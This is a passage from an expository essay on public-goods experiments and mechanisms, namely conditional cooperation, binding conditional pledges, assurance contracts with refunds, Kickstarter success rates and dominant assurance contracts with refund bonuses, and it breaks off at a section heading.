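All of this assumes that people who submit rising schedules understand the game. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, challenged that assumption by having people play with computers. A computer doesn't benefit from a contribution, so a participant who understood the game and gave only to help others should have entered zeros. Instead, participants divided into the same types as when they played with humans. The researchers suggest that many apparent cooperators don't know how to maximise their earnings.

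Confusion could also explain the decline in contributions, if people gradually learn that giving costs them money. Most experiments show participants both what the others gave and what they themselves earned, so a drop could reflect either disappointment with the others or learning about the game. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 people in Switzerland (*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*). Contributions fell most when participants saw their own earnings but not the others' contributions. Burton-Chellew and West reached a similar conclusion from data on 237 published games (*Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*).

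Learning explains some of the earlier results less well. Andreoni found in 1988 that contributions recovered when an experiment restarted, although participants should not have forgotten what they had learned. In Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, people who submitted their schedules after ten rounds of play gave much the same answers as people who submitted them before playing. If those rounds had mainly taught people that free-riding pays, those who played first should have submitted more selfish schedules.

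A more direct test is to explain the game better. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. This had no statistically significant effect on their schedules or on their contributions in a repeated game.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, required participants to answer ten control questions correctly before starting. Only 2.5% in one study and 4% in another then failed a test of their understanding of the game. Participants grouped with computers still contributed more when the computers did, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to social norms. On this view, people match a computer because they are used to matching other people, even if they know that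 it costs them money.

Two groups of critics responded in the same year. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer control questions and less feedback, so it's unclear whether the extra instruction reduced confusion. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, note that 74% of participants in the second study got a different question wrong after passing the quiz.

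Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should give to maximise his own benefit when the others had given 30 points in total. The other question, from the 2016 study, was whether the amount that maximises a player's earnings depends on what the others give. Someone who understands the game should answer "nothing" to the first and "no" to the second.

Wang and colleagues found no significant link between wrong answers to the second question and people's types, but Strømland and colleagues argue that 72 participants were too few to detect one. They cite an earlier study by Fosgaard and colleagues, in which about 40% of 2,042 people failed a question like Wang's and the mix of types differed substantially between confused and unconfused participants. In replies to both critiques, Wang and colleagues maintained that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

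The experiments with computers show that a rising schedule isn't enough to establish that someone cares about other people. But confusion is unlikely to explain all such schedules, because some people adjust them to the stakes. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, changed the game's payoffs and found that a distinct group, about a quarter of participants, matched others only when doing so increased the group's total earnings. Someone who matched by mistake would have no obvious reason to make that distinction. Baader, Gächter and colleagues also found more conditional cooperation when defecting gained a person less or cost the other player more. They conclude that conditional cooperation is not a fixed trait, so schedules collected at a marginal return of 0.4 may not predict well what the same people would do at another.

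People who match others' contributions by mistake may withdraw their conditional pledges after someone explains the payoffs, whereas people who match out of habit or to follow a norm may keep them. Granulo and colleagues found no significant effect of such an explanation, which favours habit or norms over mistakes but doesn't prove that the explanation had no effect.

Strømland and colleagues suggest that one mistake some participants make is to believe their own contribution can influence what others give in the same round. In the ordinary game it can't, because everyone decides at once. But if the others had committed themselves to schedules that responded to a participant's contribution, the belief would be correct, and even a selfish participant who understood this perfectly could choose to match their contributions.

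## Does cooperation rise when conditional offers are binding?

In the Zurich experiments, only one member of each group had a schedule that took effect. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) studies a game in which everyone makes a binding conditional offer at the same time. Players contribute either everything or nothing, and each sends a message of the form "I contribute if at least k people contribute in total". The total includes the sender, so in a group of five a player who names 1 always contributes and a player who names 6 never does. Each player chooses their own threshold, whereas an assurance contract has a single threshold set by the organiser.

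### How the offers combine

A computer finds the largest group of contributors whose conditions are all met. If all five players have named 5 or less, all five contribute. If not, the computer checks whether at least four have named 4 or less, then whether at least three have named 3 or less, and so on.

Suppose the players name 2, 3, 3, 5 and 6. Five contributors are impossible because the player who named 6 has ruled out contributing. Four are impossible because only three players named 4 or less. Those three all named 3 or less, so they contribute and the other two keep their money.

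The players' messages are often consistent with more than one outcome. If all five players name 5, their conditions hold both when everyone contributes and when nobody does. The computer picks the outcome in which everyone contributes, just as Heitzig's mechanism always carries out the highest fixed point.

### Messages that nobody can exploit

Reischmann (2015), in *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision*, works through the payoffs for five players who have one unit each and a marginal return of 0.4.

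| Number of contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 9 |
| 5 | 2.0 | – | 10 |

He calls a message exploitable if it could oblige the sender to contribute in an outcome worse for her than the present one. Suppose players 1 to 4 have named 4, 4, 3 and 3, and player 5 has named 6. The first four contribute and earn 1.6 each. If player 1 lowers her number to 3, nothing changes at first. But player 2 can then name 6 in the next round, and the other three must still contribute. Player 2 then earns 2.2, and player 1 earns 1.2. If player 1 stays at 4 and player 2 withdraws, all contributions end and player 2 earns 1.

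So player 1 is exploitable when naming 3 but not when naming 4. Which numbers are exploitable depends on what the group has already achieved. When nobody is contributing, player 1 can safely name 3, because contributing alongside two others yields 1.2 instead of 1. Only the numbers 1 and 2 are exploitable then.

The theory assumes that players revise their messages each round, never switching to a message that would immediately leave them worse off and never choosing an exploitable one. Not everyone has to be this careful. If three players name 5 and two name 1, all five contribute, and the three who named 5 protect the two trusting players. If one of the three withdrew to take advantage of those two, the other two who named 5 would also stop contributing, and the player who withdrew would get 1.8 instead of 2.

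### What "Pareto efficient" means here

Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if players behave this way, all stable outcomes are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off.

In the five-player case, this rules out two or fewer contributors, because everyone would do better if all five contributed. Three contributors remain possible, because the two free-riders earn 2.2 and would fall to 2.0 if they both joined in. Outcomes with three, four or five contributors are all efficient, and any of them can be stable.

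The theorem therefore guarantees that a group will not get stuck in an outcome that all its members would like to leave. It doesn't guarantee that everybody will contribute, that the group will earn as much as it could, or that the members will share the cost fairly. With three contributors, the group earns 8 instead of 10. The mechanism has no payments between players. If it did, the three would willingly compensate the two free-riders for joining, since each contributor would gain 0.8 and each free-rider would lose only 0.2.

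The theorem also concerns where a group ends up after enough rounds. In a single round, five players who all name 6 are in equilibrium too, because none of them can do better by changing their choice alone.

### Contribution rates in the laboratory

*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested the mechanism on 195 people in Heidelberg. They played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five, with 10 points per round to contribute or keep. The marginal return was 0.6, so only outcomes with four or five contributors are efficient, which makes the prediction stricter than in the example. If three people contribute, the free-riders earn 28 points each, but they would earn 30 if everybody contributed.

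When all the players benefited from the project and knew it, 93% contributed in the last ten rounds, compared with 60% in an ordinary public goods game. In other groups, each player had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project, and players knew only whether they themselves would benefit. Among those who did benefit, the rates were 81% and 53%.

Contributions started at similar levels in the two games and diverged later, as they fell in the ordinary game. But in the groups with uncertain benefits, conditional offers led to a complete collapse in contributions at the end, when some players tried to free-ride on an arrangement that depended on them.

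The results support the theory's prediction about final outcomes better than its account of how groups would reach them. More than 90% of participants' messages left them no worse off in the short run, but only 41% in the first setting and 53% in the second were also unexploitable, and participants showed little sign of learning. By the end, 14 of the 20 groups with conditional offers had each settled on one outcome, and all 14 outcomes were efficient. In the ordinary game, 8 of 19 groups settled, 4 of them on an efficient outcome. A few careful players may have been enough to deter free-riding, as in the example with three 5s and two 1s.

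### Offers of any size

Contributions are usually not all-or-nothing, and a more general mechanism would let each player offer to contribute x if the total reaches y. Reischmann shows that a group can get stuck if each member may make only one such offer. Suppose five players with one unit each have all offered 0.1 if the total reaches 0.5. Everyone contributes 0.1 and earns 1.1, although they could earn 2 each by contributing everything. If one player changes her offer to "1 if the total reaches 5", the others' conditions are no longer met. Nobody contributes and everyone earns only 1, so she has no reason to change her offer.

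The solution is to let each player make two offers. She can keep her old offer as a safeguard and add the more ambitious one, which takes effect only if every other player adds it too.

*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) tested this version. When players knew each other's benefits, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient and contributions were significantly higher than in the ordinary game. When they didn't, contributions were still fairly high and did not decline, but to the researchers' surprise the ordinary game did equally well. This exception matters because people outside a laboratory rarely know how much a public good is worth to everyone else. The second offer also mattered less than the theory suggests. Groups with only one offer per player contributed less in the early rounds but similar amounts later.

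### A contract that needs everyone's consent

Gürdal and colleagues tested the unanimous pledge described earlier with 96 students in Istanbul. The students played the usual four-person game for ten rounds, in 24 fixed groups. In every round, each student decided whether to consent to a contract and named a fallback contribution, which applied if anyone refused. In half the groups the contract required everyone to contribute all 20 points, and in the other half it required 10.

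| | Full contract (20 points) | Half contract (10 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual decisions to consent | 93% | 81% |
| Rounds in which all four consented | 93 of 120 | 56 of 120 |
| Groups that agreed in more than half of their rounds | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Earnings per person when the group agreed | 32 | 26 |
| Average earnings when it did not | 21.8 | 23.7 |

(The count of 56 is the sum of the published figures for each round. The paper prints a total of 57.)

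The experiment had no control group without a contract, so it compares two contracts and doesn't measure the effect of having one. The rounds without agreement can't serve as a control because they include only groups in which somebody refused the contract.

Gürdal and colleagues explain the difference by asking whether a coalition, meaning any set of players acting together, could do better by leaving the contract. Under the full contract, no coalition can, as long as the marginal return is above 1 divided by the number of players, or 0.25 here. (Their Proposition 1 prints the condition the wrong way round, as a return below that figure, but the proof requires a return above it.)

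Under the half contract, three players who left together would earn at most 24 points each instead of 26. But if all four refused the contract and each contributed 20 points anyway, they would earn 32 each, so the whole group has a reason to reject it. The paper states that a half contract would be secure at a return of 0.5 or more, but the same objection applies there, because players would earn 30 points each under the contract and 40 each with full contribution.

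Some students seem to have reasoned this way. Those who refused the half contract named an average fallback of 9.2 points, compared with 3.9 among those who consented, and in the sixth round the refusers' average was 14.3. The researchers suggest that the refusers were signalling that the group could do better than 10 each. The signal didn't work because nothing bound the others to follow, and by the ninth round the refusers' average was down to 2.1.

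The half contract was also less attractive to students who cared only about their own earnings. At the average fallbacks, a student whose three partners all consented could refuse, contribute nothing and earn about 24.7 points, only 1.3 less than by consenting. Under the full contract, she would have earned about 9 points less by refusing. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the one about coalitions, and both may be right.

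### Approving pledges after seeing them

In the experiments so far, players had to state their conditions in advance. In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) let players see each other's pledges before voting on them. The design is a simplified model of the Paris Agreement negotiations, in which each country proposed its own contribution to limiting climate change. Two players with 12 units each pledge towards a public good with a marginal return of 0.75, then vote on the pair of pledges. If both approve, they contribute what they pledged, and if either objects, both keep their 12 units.

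Self-interested players should cooperate very little under this rule. If one pledges 12 and the other 4, the first earns 12 and has nothing to gain from a veto, while the second earns 20. Each player can therefore pledge about a third of what the other does without giving the other a reason to veto, so both have a reason to undercut. With pledges in steps of two units, the theory predicts that both will pledge either 0 or 2.

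Participants in Auckland pledged 7.6 on average. They approved 70% of the pairs, so actual contributions averaged 5.5, compared with 2.6 in an ordinary game without a vote. Contributions fell over the 20 rounds in the ordinary game but not in the game with a vote.

Lippert and Tremewan attribute this to conditional cooperators, who can make a generous pledge without risk that a partner will exploit it. The vote also lets them punish a stingy partner cheaply. If one player pledges 12 and the other only 6, a veto costs the generous player 1.5 units and the other 7.5. About 90% of votes still followed the voter's financial interest, but occasional vetoes were enough to make stinginess unprofitable. On average, pledging nothing was the worst choice and pledging 8 was the best.

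Pledges worked less well in two further versions, where a failed vote left each player with either 6 or 18 units, chosen at random. Contributions averaged 3.5 when players knew these amounts before pledging and 3.3 when they learned them only after pledging, before the vote. A player who would be left with only 6 has little to gain from a veto, and her partner can take advantage of that. Average earnings were still higher than in the ordinary game in all three versions with a vote.

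### One commitment for everybody

In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) propose to remedy undercutting by having the parties negotiate a single commitment that applies to all of them, instead of choosing separate pledges.

The four-person game shows why this could help. Suppose each player proposes a contribution level and the lowest proposal binds everyone. A player who raises the common level by one point contributes one more point, but so do the other three, and she gets back 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 points. She should therefore propose 20. If somebody else proposes less, her proposal has no effect and she loses nothing by making it.

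This depends on the players having similar interests. A player whose return was only 0.2 would get back 0.8 for each point, so they would propose zero, and the rule would then hold the other three to zero. Countries differ widely in what they would gain from a stable climate and what they would pay for it, so a uniform commitment may need side payments or a way to proceed without the most reluctant countries.

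### Larger groups and single decisions

The groups in these experiments had two, four or five members. A computer held everyone's points and carried out the agreements, so nobody could default.

Most participants also had several rounds to learn. In the first round of the Istanbul experiment, only 5 of 12 groups agreed under each contract, so a single vote would have shown no difference between the two. The full contract did better from the third round, when 10 of its 12 groups agreed. Reischmann suggests that a group making a one-off decision could run his mechanism five times and carry out the result with the highest contributions. Lippert and Tremewan offer some evidence that fixed groups are not essential, because their participants met a randomly chosen partner in each round.

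Group size is a harder problem for contracts that need unanimity. If each person independently has a 93% chance of consenting, a group of four agrees about 75% of the time, which is close to what happened in Istanbul. A group of 20 would agree about 23% of the time, and a group of 50 about 3%.

Reischmann and Oechssler's mechanism doesn't require unanimity, but in a large group its efficient outcomes may barely benefit the contributors. Suppose 1,000 people have one unit each and the marginal return is 0.002, so that everyone would again earn 2 if all contributed. If 501 people contribute, each earns 1.002 and each of the 499 free-riders earns 2.002. The free-riders would lose by joining, so the outcome is Pareto efficient, and it can be stable if each contributor names 501. Each contributor would then gain 0.002 from the arrangement, and any one of them could end it by withdrawing.

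## How well do thresholds with refunds work?

Suppose a road would cost 90 and be worth 15 to each of ten villagers, or 150 in total. The organiser of an assurance contract asks each villager to pledge 9 and promises to refund everyone unless all ten pledge.

Every villager is then pivotal. One who pledges gains 6 if the other nine pledge too, and gets her 9 back if they don't, so pledging never leaves her worse off than refusing. But nobody pledging is still an equilibrium, and so is any outcome with eight or fewer pledges, because a villager can gain by changing her mind only when the other nine have pledged.

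### When the road does not need everyone

The organiser could avoid giving each villager a veto by asking for 10 each and going ahead if at least nine pledge. If all ten pledge, he keeps the extra 10.

| Other villagers who pledge | Gain from pledging 10 | Gain from not pledging |
|---|---|---|
| seven or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| eight | 5 | 0 |
| nine | 5 | 15 |

A villager now has a reason to let the others pay. Pledging is better for her only if she thinks the chance that exactly eight others will pledge is more than twice the chance that all nine will. Lower thresholds spread the cost less evenly. If six pledges were enough, the six who pledged would each pay 15 and gain nothing, while the other four would each gain 15.

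In *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analyse games in which each person either makes a fixed contribution or gives nothing. They prove that it is an equilibrium for exactly the required number of people to contribute, with or without refunds. Refunds never remove an equilibrium of this kind, but they can add others. In the village, five people who had each paid 10 without a refund would regret it because the road would not go ahead. If they got their money back, they would have no reason to regret pledging, so the group could get stuck at five pledges as well as at none.

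The theory doesn't determine which villager stays out. If the villagers can't agree, one possible outcome is an equilibrium in which each pledges with probability 9/11, or about 82%. The village then gets its road only 43% of the time, and each villager gains about 2.5 on average. Without refunds, this kind of equilibrium would not exist. A villager would risk 10 only if she had at least a two-thirds chance of being pivotal, and when everyone pledges with the same probability, that chance never exceeds 39%.

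A larger group is much less likely to reach the threshold. Suppose 100 villagers need 90 pledges of 10 for a road that costs 900. In the corresponding equilibrium, each villager pledges with a probability of about 76%, and the group reaches the threshold about 3 times in 10,000. Palfrey and Rosenthal find that equilibria in which people randomise "disappear" as the number of players grows.

### How theory rules out failure

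Thresholds with refunds work better when people can choose how much to pledge. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) study this case in *Provision of Public Goods*. Pledges can then settle at exactly the cost, as in the earlier example of a good that cost 40 points, and everyone who has pledged anything is pivotal.

However, there are still equilibria in which the project fails. If the others' pledges total less than 75, no villager would want to make up the difference. Bagnoli and Lipman exclude these outcomes with a refinement, an extra test that an equilibrium has to pass, called undominated perfect equilibrium. It first discards any choice that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. It then requires each player's choice to remain best when there is a small chance that the others will make mistakes.

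Their example, scaled up, is two neighbours who want a streetlight that costs 100 and is worth 60 to each. Neither can gain by pledging 60 or more, so each can expect the other to pledge less than 60. A pledge of 40 or less can then never complete the sum, while a slightly larger one might. Both should pledge more than 40, and in equilibrium their pledges add up to 100. If pledges of 60 or more weren't ruled out first, a neighbour's most likely mistake might be to pledge the whole 100, and the best response to that is to pledge nothing.

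Bagnoli and Lipman prove that, for any number of people, the outcomes that pass this test are exactly those in the core. In these outcomes, the group always pays for the good if it is worth more than it costs.

The test unrealistically assumes that people act on very unlikely events. Suppose all ten villagers must pledge 9 each, and each expects the others to refuse, apart from a 1% chance of pledging by mistake. The chance that all nine others pledge by mistake is 1 in a billion billion. In theory, a villager should still pledge, because she loses nothing if the others refuse. But if she has to walk to the village hall, she will stay at home, because the chance of success is too small to justify the walk.

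### Private values and several projects

The theorem also assumes that everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else. Bagnoli and Lipman argue that a little uncertainty about this does not matter much, but that people who are less sure may contribute less and accept a higher risk of failure.

More uncertainty can make a unanimous contract fail even when nobody is holding back. Suppose each villager has a 10% chance of valuing the road at only 5 and therefore refusing to pay 9. The chance that all ten pledge is then only 35%, although the road would be worth building even if half the village valued it at only 5. The organiser can't solve this by charging less to people who value the road less, because everyone would claim to be one of them.

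Giving people a free choice of amount doesn't fully solve the problem either. Barbieri and Malueg (2019) describe the efficiency of such games under private information as unsatisfactory, with mixed results even for two players whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. (In that case Laussel and Palfrey found efficient equilibria when the good costs more than 1, using a less demanding definition of efficiency that allows for private information.)

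People may also be unsure of the threshold. McBride (2003) predicts that a small increase in this uncertainty will raise participation if the good is worth a lot to each person and lower it if the good is worth little. One reason uncertainty might help is that a villager who doesn't know whether nine pledges are enough can't be confident that hers is unnecessary.

A single threshold also stops working when the group could build more than one unit. In another of Bagnoli and Lipman's examples, scaled up here by 100, two people each value a first streetlight at 100 and a second at 70. One light costs 100 and two cost 230. They should build both, because the second adds 140 in value and only 130 in cost. But if their contributions add up to 230, at least one of them is paying 115 or more. He can cut his contribution by 100 and still have the first light, losing only 70 in value. Bagnoli and Lipman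 solve this by collecting money in rounds, one light at a time, and stopping as soon as a round falls short. This restores the sharp threshold at each step, though they need a stricter version of their test to prove it works.

### Success rates in the laboratory

Most laboratory comparisons find that refunds increase contributions. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) cites three early ones, by Dawes and colleagues in 1986, Rapoport and Eshed-Levy in 1989, and Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker in 1989. Participants in the first two could give either a fixed amount or nothing, while those in the third chose how much to give. All three found higher contributions with a refund, although the 1986 difference was not statistically significant.

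Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, found that groups gave significantly more, and reached the threshold more easily, when members could contribute any part of their money instead of all or nothing. A refund encouraged them further, and List and Lucking-Reiley note that it helped more when the threshold was relatively high. That makes sense if people hold back for fear of losing their money, since a high threshold is easier to miss.

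Higher contributions do not always bring success. In a 2000 survey, Croson and Marks reported that groups in threshold experiments typically succeeded about 40 to 60% of the time. They also found that people contribute more when a good has a higher ratio of total value to cost, which they call the step return. The road's step return is 150/90, or about 1.67.

How the organiser uses money above the threshold also matters. Bagnoli and Lipman's theorem still holds if he returns the excess, as long as paying one more dollar never increases a person's rebate by more than a dollar. List and Lucking-Reiley cite an experiment by Marks and Croson in which people contributed more when the excess bought more of something useful than when it was returned in proportion to their contributions or wasted. In *Voluntary revelation of the demand for public goods*, Rondeau, Schulze and Poe (1999) tested a refund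 with a proportional rebate in a game people played only once. They found that, under some conditions, total pledges were a good measure of what the good was worth to the whole group.

Other one-shot results are less encouraging. In *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010) added a minimum project size to a game in which smaller contributions would otherwise have done some good. Groups often failed to coordinate, and the thresholds were "ineffective at best and often counterproductive" across a range of threshold levels and refund rates. A group has to impose this kind of threshold on itself, unlike a threshold set by the price of a road or a statue.

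Competition between projects makes coordination harder still. In *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses*, Cason and Zubrickas (2019) ran a laboratory crowdfunding site where participants could watch pledges accumulate and add to their own until a deadline. Under the standard refund rule, only 30% of projects succeeded when several were open at once, and coordination was better with a single project. They point out that Bagnoli and Lipman's refinement can rule out low contributions only when there is one project, and that later experiments with several public goods also had lower success rates.

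### Field trials

List and Lucking-Reiley tested refunds in a real appeal. In late 1999 they wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida on behalf of a new environmental policy centre at a university. They divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a separate $3,000 computer. The letters gave different figures for how much of the money the centre already had. If a group missed its target, half of the groups were promised a refund, and the rest were told that the centre would spend the money on other expenses.

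| Money already raised | Target for the group | Given without a refund offer | Given with a refund offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | $202 | $379 |
| 33% | $2,000 | $805 | $863 |
| 67% | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 |

The groups with a refund offer gave 21% more in total because their average gift was larger, though they had no more donors. The amount already raised had a much bigger effect. The two groups that started with 67% of the goal gave more than five times as much as the two that started with 10%.

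The refund didn't change whether any target was met. Both groups that started at 67% passed their targets, and the other four fell far short. The centre had to return $1,242 to donors in the two unsuccessful refund groups, which left it with $1,775 from people offered a refund, compared with $2,492 from people who weren't. A refund therefore costs an organiser money if a partial sum would have been useful, unless it brings in enough extra to reach the threshold.

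None of the 183 donors was pivotal. The largest gift was $250, and the group that received it would have passed its target by more than $500 without it. Donors couldn't know this in advance, but with 500 households in each group, they had little reason to think that a gift of $20 or $40 would determine whether the target was met. Their gifts are hard to explain by self-interest alone.

*The Private Provision of Public Goods*, by Rose, Clark and colleagues, reports laboratory and field tests of an electricity programme that funds renewable energy through fixed contributions from customers. Customers get their money back if too few sign up, and any excess pays for additional benefits. The study is one of several that associate a money-back guarantee with higher contributions than an open-ended appeal for donations.

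### Kickstarter's record

A large majority of Kickstarter's unsuccessful campaigns miss their goals by a wide margin. *Kickstarting the crowdfunding trends* (Crisostomo and van der Spek, 2012) described this pattern three years after the site opened. Cason and Zubrickas give figures for October 2018, and Kickstarter's *Stats* page had similar figures in April 2024.

| | October 2012 | October 2018 | April 2024 |
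|---|---|---|---|
| Projects launched | – | 420,650 | 624,712 |
| Success rate | 44% | 36% | 41% |
| Share of failures that raised nothing | about 20% | 21% | 15% |
| Share of failures that raised up to 20% of the goal, but more than nothing | 61% | 63% | 66% |

EBSCO, a publisher of reference articles, also gives a success rate of 41%, and reports that backers had funded 292,730 projects by January 2026.

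These rates cover every project since the site began, so they change slowly. Subtracting the 2018 figures from the 2024 figures implies that about 51% of the projects that ended in between succeeded. Only about 1% of the failures in that period had raised nothing. This sharp drop may mean that the site changed how it handles or counts these projects.

Near misses are rare on Kickstarter. By April 2024, only 6,622 of the 364,448 failed projects had reached more than 80% of their goals, and 79% of all projects that got past 20% had succeeded. In the road example, a villager gains by paying the remainder herself once the gap is below 15. Similarly, when a Kickstarter project nears its goal, a few keen backers or the organiser's family may close the gap.

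### Failed coordination or weak projects?

These figures fit both explanations. When a project stalls at 5% of its goal, potential backers may want it but hold back because they see few others pledging, or they may not want it at any price.

Laboratory experiments can separate the two, because the experimenters decide what each project is worth. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put people in groups of ten with several two-minute campaigns open at once. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars and was worth between 20 and 100 to each person, who knew only their own value. The average project was worth 600 to the group and the least valuable was worth 469, so every project was worth funding. Under the standard refund rule, campaigns that started slowly still failed, usually by a large margin.

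The timing of pledges suggests conditional cooperation. Pledges cost nothing until a campaign succeeds, so in the theory Cason and colleagues set out, it shouldn't matter whether people pledge early or late. In practice, the total pledged by the halfway point predicted success well, and participants did not rush to make up for a slow start. They seem to have taken low early pledges as a sign that others were free-riding, and stopped contributing themselves.

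So failed coordination alone can produce the Kickstarter pattern, even when every project is worth funding. This doesn't show how many Kickstarter failures it causes, because real projects vary far more in quality than the laboratory ones, and many potential backers never hear of them. Cason and colleagues cite research by Mollick in which organisers with ten times as many Facebook friends were twice as likely to succeed. Friends might help by pledging early, or they might just be the people who hear about the project.

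Kickstarter's own programmes suggest that preparation or publicity can make a large difference. According to Kickstarter's *A Year in Review* (2025), its six Open Calls, which invited people to launch projects, supported nearly 700 first-time creators and 800 returning ones and had a success rate close to 80%. This figure doesn't show whether the people who responded had better projects than average or the calls brought them more attention.

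### Rewards that only backers receive

Games, design and technology accounted for about 71% of the money pledged on Kickstarter by April 2024, and backers of such projects usually expect to receive a product. The largest campaign of 2025, for example, was for a 3D-texture printer. Someone who wants a printer from the campaign has to pledge, whereas people can use a road that others paid for.

A private reward could give a villager a reason to pledge even when her pledge isn't needed. Suppose the organiser of the road needs nine pledges of 10 and gives everyone who pledges a load of gravel that is worth 12 to them. If nine others have pledged, a villager gains 17 by pledging and 15 by staying out. However, the organiser must also pay for the gravel, and the villager might still not bother to pledge if she expects the campaign to fail.

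Rewards don't guarantee success, because people also have to want them. Technology projects had a success rate of only 23.3%, about the same as the 23.5% for journalism, which people can often read without paying. The rate for comics was 66.7%.

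## Does paying contributors when a campaign fails help it succeed?

A refund bonus turns the road campaign into a dominant assurance contract. Suppose all ten villagers must again pledge 9 each, and everyone who pledges gets a refund plus 2 if the campaign fails. A villager who pledges then gains 6 if the other nine pledge too and 2 if anyone refuses, while she gains nothing by refusing. Even if we subtract 1 for the walk to the village hall, she gains 5 if the campaign succeeds and 1 if it fails.

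Tabarrok (1998) introduced this arrangement in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*. If everyone follows the incentives, all ten villagers pledge and the organiser pays no bonus. Tabarrok compares the bonus offer to a promise to repay all bank depositors in full, which can prevent a bank run and so cost nothing. In theory the bonus can be tiny, as long as it exceeds the cost of pledging. But the organiser takes a risk, because he owes 18 if only nine villagers pledge.

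An organiser who knew what the road was worth to the villagers could charge each of them almost 15 and keep nearly 60 after paying for it. Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to push the price back towards 9.

### When the road needs only nine pledges

In the other version of the campaign, the organiser asks each villager for 10 and builds the road if at least nine pledge. A bonus of 2 changes only the first row of the payoffs.

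| Other villagers who pledge | Gain from pledging 10 | Gain from not pledging |
|---|---|---|
| seven or fewer | 2 | 0 |
| eight | 5 | 0 |
| nine | 5 | 15 |

Pledging is no longer a dominant strategy, because a villager who expects the other nine to pay would rather stay out. Tabarrok proves that the project still succeeds in every equilibrium where nobody randomises, if the good is worth more to each person than the price. In those equilibria, exactly the required number of people pledge and the rest free-ride. Failure is not stable, because anyone who expects it would pledge to collect the bonus.

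If every villager instead pledges with the same probability, that probability is about 86% in equilibrium, and the bonus raises the road's chance of going ahead from 43% to 59%. The bonus makes far more difference in a large group. When 100 villagers need 90 pledges, a bonus of 2 raises their chance of success from about 3 in 10,000 to about 28%, because if success were much less likely, everyone would pledge to collect the bonus. The campaign still fails 72% of the time, and the organiser then owes roughly 170 in bonuses.

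### When the organiser doesn't know what people would pay

Tabarrok also considers the case where people value the good differently and each person knows only their own value. Each person then pledges if their value is above a cutoff, which depends on the price, the bonus and the number of pledges required. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the good costs nothing to produce, the organiser earns most by requiring half the group to pledge and setting the price and bonus so that people who value the good above 0.5 do so. The campaign then succeeds only half the time, and in a large group the bonus has to be about as big as the price.

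Success is more likely when people's values are similar. In an example with 100 people whose values cluster around 0.5, the organiser does best by requiring everyone to pledge, and the cutoff is only 0.243. (Tabarrok gives the chance of success as over 99%, but on his figures that is the chance that any one person pledges. The chance that all 100 do is about 90%.)

He also derives a formula for the organiser's average income after paying bonuses but before paying for the good:

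cutoff × required pledges × chance that exactly that many people pledge.

With 100 people whose values are spread evenly, the organiser's income is about 0.5 × 50 × 0.08, or 2, while the good is worth about 50 to the group. With 10,000 people the income is about 20 and the good is worth about 5,000. Income grows only tenfold when the group grows a hundredfold, because the number of pledges is less likely to match the threshold exactly. The forum post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* treats this as the main reason to doubt that these contracts can raise much money compared with, for example, copyright, when organisers can't identify many people who value a good above some minimum. The post suggests that advanced AI might do better, because it could predict what people want and because software agents could make their code public.

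### Bonuses that grow with the pledge

Zubrickas extended the idea in 2014 to campaigns where people choose how much to pledge. Cason and Zubrickas use a version with a fixed bonus rate, r. If the good is worth v to a contributor who pledges x, she gains

v − x if the campaign reaches its target, and r × x if it does not.

Suppose the road costs 90 and the bonus for a failed campaign is 20% of each pledge. If pledges total less than 90, any villager can earn a larger bonus by pledging a little more, so a failing campaign is never stable. If the campaign does fail, the organiser owes less than 18 in bonuses, because they are 20% of a total below 90.

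The bonus also limits how unevenly the villagers can share the cost. If pledges total exactly 90, any villager could make the campaign fail by pledging slightly less, and she would then collect about a fifth of her pledge. A villager who pledges x has no reason to do this if her net gain from the road, 15 − x, is at least 0.2x, so x can be at most 12.5. Without a bonus, she might have to pay up to 15. If the bonus is two thirds of the pledge, the limit falls to 9, and the only stable outcome is for everyone to pay 9. With any larger bonus the campaign can't succeed, because the villagers would collect more in bonuses by stopping just short of 90 than they would gain from the road after paying for it.

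### Bonuses in the laboratory

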